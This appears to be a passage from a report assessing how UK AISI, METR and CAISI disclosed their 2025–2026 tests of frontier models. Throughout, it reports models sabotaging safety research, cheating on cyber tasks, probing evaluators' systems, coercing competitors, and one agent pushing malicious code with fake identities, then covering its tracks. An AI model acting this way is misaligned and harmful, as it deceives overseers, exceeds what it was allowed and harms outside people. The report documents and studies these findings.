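Anthropic's card has a page and a half on outside cyber tests, which it attributes to unnamed "external partners". UK AISI was probably one of them, because the results closely match its own account. In both accounts, the model is the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, fails on a second range that simulates industrial equipment, and appears able to attack small, poorly defended networks. The accounts differ on how long an expert would need for the corporate range, which Anthropic put at over 10 hours.

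If the two accounts describe the same tests, the card leaves out two important details. Anthropic wrote that the model "solved" the corporate range but didn't mention that it failed in seven of ten attempts, which makes the model look more reliable than it was. Anthropic also reported that the model failed on the industrial range, and said this limited the size of the overall improvement. But it left out UK AISI's warning against reading much into that failure, and the omission makes the model look less dangerous. UK AISI explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the range, so the test hadn't really measured its skill with industrial systems.

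The card also includes a result missing from UK AISI's post. In a harder test of whether the model could break out of a sealed computing environment, the model found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. Each account therefore contains information that the other lacks.

### The other outside tests

Anthropic reported the most figures for a set of tests on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Again it didn't name the tester, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* attributes such tests to UK AISI. The passage also has British spellings such as "behaviour", while Anthropic wrote most of the card in American English. This is a small clue that a British tester drafted at least part of the passage.

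The testers found no sabotage when they gave Mythos Preview research tasks. They then showed it records in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine the research in small ways, to see whether it would continue. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output misrepresented its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

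Anthropic didn't give the number of runs, but readers can work out a rough minimum. Opus 4.6 must have made at least 19 continued attempts for 5% of them to show this mismatch, assuming ordinary rounding. At a rate of about 3%, 19 attempts would require more than 500 runs, so the sample was probably large enough to take the percentages seriously. The zero for unprompted sabotage is harder to interpret. When the testers asked the model to tell real work from test scenarios, it was right 78% of the time, so, as the card's account warns, it may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

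Anthropic called the result disappointing and the weakness fairly narrow, but it published the result and included a version of it among its key findings. This is evidence that developers use system cards to report bad news from outsiders as well as good.

Another unnamed tester examined Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research. The model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning problem, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement the same insights. They also reported that the model was poor at judging which ideas were good and drew overconfident conclusions. They had too little time to run many experiments, so they treated the score as a lower bound. A difference of two insights on a single task is weak evidence, and the testers added that this task may have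 been especially easy to automate because the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

Anthropic did name Andon Labs, which ran a simulation in which AI agents compete to make money from vending machines. The instructions told each agent that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year. According to Andon, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic gave no scores or number of runs. It said its own tests suggested that the final model would behave somewhat better, but it had been unable to give Andon access to that version to check. Andon may also have lost credit as the result spread, because Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) described what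 appears to be the same episode as an "internal test".

Eleos AI Research and an outside clinical psychiatrist also assessed the model's welfare, meaning whether it might have experiences that matter morally. *Overview*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the card, reports that the psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions and found a relatively healthy personality organisation, with concerns about aloneness and discontinuity. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Readers could learn about this mistake because Anthropic keeps a list of changes and Eleos had a written report to compare the card with.

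### METR and CAISI

In a single sentence covering both groups, Anthropic wrote that METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had tested the model before release and that Anthropic had "incorporated their findings" into its own risk assessment, but it didn't say what the findings were.

Anthropic relied on outside reviewers at one of the most sensitive points in the card. Its internal index of capabilities had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in trend. That raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic concluded, mainly from interviews with the people involved, that human researchers had made the identifiable advances without significant help from AI. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. It said that external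 reviewers had received more detail and referred readers to the section on outside testing. That section mentions METR and Epoch AI but gives no indication of whether either agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

Even less is public about CAISI's testing. Anthropic thanked outside testers, "including government organizations", but didn't name CAISI when describing their work. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the US administration didn't disclose the details of its testing agreements with AI companies, and NIST gave no list of CAISI's completed evaluations. Readers of the card therefore can't tell whether CAISI tested Mythos Preview.

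The table applies the reporting checklist, scored as before, to the tests of capability and behaviour that outsiders ran.

| Tester and source | Tasks and scores published | Items met | Items partly met | Total out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, own post | Expert tasks: 73% success. 32-step range: finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Baseline; tester's conclusion | Version; access; tasks; elicitation; uncertainty | 4.5 |
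| Unnamed, research sabotage, card | Continued sabotage in 12% (early version) and 7% (later version) of cases; none unprompted | Baseline | Version; access; tasks; elicitation; uncertainty; conclusion | 4 |
| Unnamed, AI research, card | One task: 4 of 5 insights | Baseline | Version; tasks; elicitation; uncertainty; conclusion | 3.5 |
| Unnamed, cyber, card | Corporate range solved, industrial range not; no success rates | Baseline | Version; tasks; elicitation; conclusion | 3 |
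| Andon Labs, card | Behaviour described; no scores | Baseline | Version; tasks; elicitation; conclusion | 3 |
| METR and Epoch AI, card | None | None | None | 0 |
| CAISI | Not named in the card's accounts of outside tests | None | None | No result to score |

UK AISI's post scored highest in this comparison, but well below METR's own reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7 and 6.5. UK AISI didn't say which version of Mythos Preview it had tested, which safeguards were active, or how many capture-the-flag tasks it used. The low score partly reflects the format, since UK AISI published a short summary and referred readers to a paper for a fuller description of the range. METR's reports stated who could edit or block the published results, but neither UK AISI nor Anthropic did.

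### Names without findings and findings without names

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview named the nonprofit METR but gave none of its findings. It gave several paragraphs of findings from testers that probably included a government institute, UK AISI, without naming the institute. Readers might have expected the nonprofit's results to be more visible.

The reason isn't clear from the checklist, which measures only what was made public. METR may have sent Anthropic a long private report that Anthropic reduced to half a sentence, or METR may have run a quick check with little to describe. The correction about Eleos shows that a few lines in a card can be based on a fuller written report.

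It's also hard to know who chose to stay silent, since METR may have had its own reasons. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation report between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so it includes no full report on Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of the model to its time-horizon chart only in May, so it may not have had a number it trusted in April. A government institute may also prefer to announce its own results, as UK AISI did with its cyber tests.

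A developer's terms can also restrict what testers publish. OpenAI's terms give testers more freedom to publish after a model is released, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says this applies only to independent tests of the released model. If Anthropic applied similar terms to Mythos Preview, that freedom would have helped testers little, because the company never put the model on general sale.

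### Later cards

Anthropic changed how it reported METR's testing only slightly in its next cards. In its summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that METR's testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers in AI research. It used nearly the same words about Claude Fable 5.1. Readers at least learned the direction of METR's findings, but "consistent with" could mean that METR had strong evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, or merely that a brief test hadn't contradicted it. METR lists no separate report on either model that would settle this.

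The September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, which included the summary that METR drafted and approved, was better in this respect. METR also published an evaluation report on that model. So Anthropic's disclosure didn't steadily increase or decrease, and it seems to have depended heavily on the arrangement for each model.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs while testing Anthropic's most capable models. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human rejected it. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour,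 paused some external cyber evaluations, and tightened containment and monitoring.

Anthropic then kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing. In its own simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement on a problem that a government tester had helped to expose, but UK AISI had no chance to check it before release.

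Some researchers expected such disputes to become more common. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators access close to an employee's. By November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) was warning that tensions over publishing the findings already threatened the independence of that work. Closer access gives evaluators more to report, including more that the company may want to keep private.

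## The UK AI Security Institute: private results first, public reports later

UK AISI has tested developers' models since November 2023. For its first two years, it shared most of its findings only with government and the companies concerned. It now publishes much more, including unflattering results about named developers and an account of its own mistakes.

### Colour names

The British government promised some openness when it set up the institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave governments a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations". The paper also argued that only governments could test for national security risks, but governments can disclose the least about those tests.

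In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, announced that it would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. But it would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

The AI Security Institute published its first results in May 2024. It tested five language models from major developers and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several completed cyber challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. The institute reported that all five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety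 results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

The colour labels kept readers from learning which models had the weakest safeguards, even though anyone could already use these models and there was no unreleased product to protect. In the *Fourth progress report*, the AI Security Institute's chair wrote that the institute had also tested a frontier model before release, and promised to share more about such tests in due course.

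The AI Security Institute had published a few results under models' real names before it went back to withholding them in its largest report. *Updates on AISI's work* lists two pre-deployment evaluations that the institute ran jointly with its American counterpart, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 that December. In November 2025 the institute described testing three named Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, for misalignment.

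### Two years of tests in one report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that it was changing course because AI was advancing so quickly that the public needed accessible evidence about it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also listed building trust and drawing attention to the institute's technical work among the aims.

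The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models and doesn't label any model or company. The institute said it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. Three of the report's findings show how much information remains without those labels.

The best models of late 2023 completed less than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. Two years later the figure was 50%, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Tasks at that level typically require more than ten years' experience. The institute plotted such results as a line that rises whenever a new model beats the previous best score. Readers can see from the line how fast the frontier is moving, but they can't tell from it alone how far behind other developers were or whether one company set most of the records.

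Readers can work out models' actual biology scores from what the institute published. It gave the scores relative to a baseline from human experts, who answered 38% of its biology questions correctly. Models in 2022 scored 0.4 below that baseline, and the best in 2025 scored 0.6 above it. These figures must be proportions of the baseline rather than percentage points, because 40 points below 38% would be a negative score. The actual scores were therefore about 23% in 2022 and 61% in 2025. So a model described as "far beyond" PhD level still got about 39% of the questions wrong, but readers can't tell which model it was.

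Anonymity is a bigger problem for the jailbreak result. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute presented this roughly 40-fold difference as evidence that some safeguards were improving. But it also found that recent models from different companies varied enormously. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours. If the two models came from different companies, part of the difference may reflect how much each company spent on safeguards rather than six months of progress, and readers can't tell without the models' names.

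An organisation choosing an AI product would also want to know which ones were so easily compromised. Naming them might have helped attackers choose a target, at least until the developers fixed the weaknesses, but the institute didn't give that as its reason for not naming them.

Readers can sometimes guess which model a result belongs to. The charts plot models by release date, so readers can match a record-setting result to a model released at that time. Later publications narrow the choice further. In its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the institute said that no model could complete expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. But readers who guess the model correctly still can't be sure of the version, because the institute sometimes tested a later version than the one whose release date it plotted. Some versions also had different safeguards from the public product.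 For the two jailbroken models, readers have few clues beyond the six-month gap.

The institute acknowledged that all these results may underestimate what the models could do. It often couldn't train the models further, and it didn't give them as much computation as possible. Two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

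### A faster trend, three months later

The institute published more about named models in 2026, and in May it returned to one of the report's main trends. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a version of METR's time horizon, with cyber tasks and a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

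In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which means the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though the institute couldn't tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

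The test was almost too easy for the newest models. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the long tasks didn't show where its ability ran out. The institute had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of what it allowed in its simulated networks, because without a limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes results comparable over time, but they understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the models.

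The trend before Mythos Preview is better supported. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the institute calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. METR used different tasks but much the same method, so the two figures could agree even if the method is flawed.

The dates give a rare measure of how far the public was behind. The December report put the horizon's doubling time at roughly eight months, which the institute described as an upper bound. The institute had a much shorter estimate in February and published it in May. A three-month delay is short compared with academic publishing, but at the new rate the horizon goes through more than half a doubling in that time.

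The delay was longer for some results on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It compared this with the six-to-ten-month gap it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. The December report had also discussed the gap between open and closed models, but used outside data on general ability. In July the institute and CAISI also published an assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

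### Cheating

Later in July the institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reflected badly on two of its most important partners. The institute examined GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview from Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat on its cyber tasks.

These were capture-the-flag tasks with set limits, and the institute counted going outside those limits or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. Some models searched the internet for the answer. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, including the one they were running on.

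The institute ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Another AI system read each run's full record and flagged attempts to cheat. The institute refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases found by hand, but still expected it to miss some attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Those rates amount to about 67 and 37 attempts, a difference too large to attribute to chance if the runs were independent. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, so the institute suspected that training methods mattered as well as ability.

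Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Undetected cheating could distort the AI Security Institute's other published results, as it could have distorted METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said its staff read through records by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating had inflated the results. But outsiders can't check this without the records, and the assurance covers only cheating the staff could recognise.

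In one case, the institute accidentally gave a model a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept working on it, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed, and the institute tightened its security.

### The incident

A week after that post, on July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This alerted the institute to the unauthorised actions that led Anthropic to pause some outside testing. The institute's *Incident Report* describes those actions in detail.

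The Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

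Unauthorised actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the five other models. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and some later agents built on its work. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

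The institute also described its own errors. Nobody had watched the tests live, and the agents hadn't been told to leave real people alone. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent had to exceed the permitted limits to solve the task, much like the impossible task in the July study. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

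This is good evidence that a government security body can publish findings that embarrass both its partners and itself. It is weaker evidence that the institute would always do so. The attack took place partly in public, on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the institute had to notify GitHub and the people affected, so the story might well have come out anyway. The July cheating study is the better example of voluntary disclosure, because the institute had more freedom to keep it private.

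The institute kept naming developers afterwards. On September 28 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On October 23 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

### What the institute still keeps private

The institute keeps its main chemistry and biology questions private. It withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and its original policy also gave manipulation as a reason for keeping methods confidential. These are good reasons to withhold a test question or a working jailbreak, but they don't explain why it would withhold a model's name or total score. The restriction on "proprietary" information might explain that if a developer's agreement with the institute covers test results, and the restriction on "sensitive" information could cover almost anything.

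The reporting checklist gives these results for the two studies and the Trends Report:

| Item | Trends Report, December 2025 | Cyber trend, May 2026 | Cheating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version | Not met: no names | Partly met: names but not exact versions | Partly met: names but not exact versions |
| 2. Access | Partly met: general description | Partly met: safeguards not stated | Partly met: limits on access to reasoning |
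| 3. Tasks and number | Partly met: high-risk details withheld | Partly met: no total number of tasks | Partly met: types of task described |
| 4. Elicitation | Partly met: general limits | Met: token limit and its effects | Partly met: no prompting to cheat |
| 5. Scores with uncertainty | Met | Met | Partly met: rates are minimum estimates |
| 6. Baseline | Met: human experts | Met: human times | Met: other models |
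| 7. Tester's own conclusion | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. Who could edit or block | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Total out of 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The anonymous report scores as well by this count as the study that named all five models, which shows a flaw in weighting every item equally. If a report doesn't name the model, outsiders can't repeat the test on the same model or compare the result with the developer's own account, however well the tester meets the other items.

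All three fail the last item, where METR's reports did well. The institute's posts don't say whether a developer saw them in advance or could ask for changes. The unflattering results suggest that the institute had a good deal of freedom over what to publish, perhaps complete freedom. But readers can't tell whether it found something worse than the cheating study that summer and couldn't publish it.

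### Which government tests first

The AI Security Institute can't publish findings about a model it can't test. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, questioned the voluntary system, which allowed testing only if companies agreed, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. In September 2026 the US government became a second obstacle to testing.

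Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

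The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official told Politico, "Because they're American companies". The official also said this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument for this is reasonable. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those before more people had access. But British testers would add few people to those who already had access, and the two countries had tested models jointly in 2024. The claim about every new model is also hard to check. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before publishing its results in April, but the US might have tested that model even earlier.

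Anthropic appeared to have complied already by withholding Mythos 5.1. It had announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model. Stan reported that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

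The White House's request is a simpler explanation than the idea that Anthropic was punishing the institute for publicising the July incident. The request applied equally to OpenAI, whose model had played a much smaller part in the incident. Still, outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic was glad of the excuse. The request didn't end the institute's work on new American models, since it published its GPT-6 Astra results four days after Politico's story, although it may have obtained that model before the request or tested it after release.

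The restriction seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, allowing American developers to give UK AISI early access again. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, treated this as a softening of the American position on international safety work. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request. Even if the Telegraph was right, the change allows developers to share their models with the institute but does not require them to.

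## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the 2026 halt to its reports

CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, has published far less about the models it tests. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025. A year later, when it had published only five reports on models, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing them.

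### Five reports and more than 40 evaluations

The table lists CAISI's public reports on particular models, including one that appeared after the halt.

| Published | Model | Tested with UK AISI? | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US) | Yes | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (US) | Yes | Yes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (China) | No | No |
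| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | No | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | No | No |
| July 2026, after the halt | Kimi K3 (China) | Yes | No |

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it didn't say that CAISI had published them. Some accounts of the halt treated them all as public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, described "a public track record of more than forty evaluations", which makes the halt look like a much bigger loss than it was.

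The public share may be even smaller than five in 40. NIST mentioned "more than 40 such evaluations" straight after describing what CAISI's agreements with developers allow, so the total may include only tests done under those agreements. CAISI didn't need an agreement to test the Chinese models. If those tests aren't in the total, only the two reports from 2024 cover evaluations that are, and both date from before the centre had its current name.

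CAISI has also published work on methods. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models, a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, and research on AI agents. This work helps other testers but contains little or no evidence about what a new model can do.

The first report on Chinese models was the broadest. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The gaps in ability were largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, and the gaps in security were larger still. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models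 to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates".

Three months later, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks on one cyber benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%. These reports gave the public some government test results on American models too, though only on models that anyone could already use.

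### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

Readers could use the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro to check the developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were not public: PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a software tool in a different programming language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommended.

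| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | No result | 63% | 46% |
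| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ:

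P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The curve has the same shape as METR's, but CAISI estimates a task's difficulty from the models' own results instead of from how long people take, so a task counts as hard if most models fail it. The result shows how models compare with one another but not with people.

CAISI then rescaled the scores so that each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6, which scores 199 points higher, has about a 76% chance, and GPT-5.5, which scores 460 points higher, has about a 93% chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are 51 points apart, which is about the size of the combined margin of error, so the two may be equally capable.

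### What readers can dispute

The eight-month figure depends heavily on the three benchmarks where DeepSeek V4 Pro fell well behind Opus 4.6: the cyber tasks, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. DeepSeek beat Opus on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. If that rule applied to these nine benchmarks alone, the three where DeepSeek fell well behind would make up half the total, and the three mathematics tests together only a fifth. Someone who mainly wanted a model for mathematics could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek was hardly behind.

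The cyber score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the cyber tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. The nine benchmarks included no other cyber test, so a fifth of the weight may rest on this partly estimated score. CAISI also gave a margin of error for each combined score but none for the eight-month figure, and its table has no column for GPT-5, the model that figure is about.

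CAISI had already addressed some of these points in the report. It said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them for their results. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test, which makes a faulty set-up less likely, and it gave all the models the same agent software and token budgets. It also acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' and suggested reasons.

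The advance commitment is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, although CAISI cited no public record of it. The commitment doesn't settle whether equal weights make sense. Outsiders also can't repeat the two non-public tests, on which DeepSeek did badly. But if CAISI had used only public tests, DeepSeek might have trained on the questions, which would have made the comparison worse.

CAISI promised a longer account of the method "in the near future" and a full description of PortBench at some later date. The reported order to stop publishing came less than six weeks after these promises. In July, CAISI was still referring readers to its earlier reports for details of the method.

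In September 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This time, DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That finding was awkward for the administration, so although CAISI's reports served a political purpose, it didn't publish only what flattered American companies.

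### From the May agreements to the order to stop

Four days after the DeepSeek report, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and that experts from across government could take part in the tests. Axios reported that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the announcement and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work.

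Within a week, the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on May 11, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The department and the White House didn't immediately explain why. Deleting the page didn't by itself cancel any agreement, and Rozen reported no sign that the testing had stopped.

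On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that it came amid growing concern about models helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within government.

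The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials thinking the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Members of Congress who later asked about the instruction cited press reports instead of any official document.

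If the Journal's account is right, officials ordered a pause tied to setting up a new system rather than a permanent ban. That difference matters less because the administration gave no end date and did not say what would happen to reports already in preparation.

On June 12, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions on June 30. Five Democratic senators described the episode in an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), and said that officials had later called the concern a narrow jailbreak finding. The letter doesn't say who was responsible for the finding, so it can't be counted as a CAISI report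 that the halt suppressed. But the episode shows that an unpublished finding can lead the government to restrict access to a model.

### Support from a Republican senator

The first detailed objection from Congress came from a Republican, Ted Budd of North Carolina. In a June 26 letter, he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the National Security Agency's involvement and accepted that some information needed protection, but he argued that open findings help other researchers build on CAISI's work. He also noted that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

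Budd's first point applies to both Chinese models and unreleased American ones. His second is an argument only for publishing results on Chinese models, so it gives the administration no particular reason to publish what CAISI learns about the American ones.

The day before, the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Congress had appropriated no more than $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was not enough and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until lawmakers could work out the right figure.

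### The Kimi K3 report

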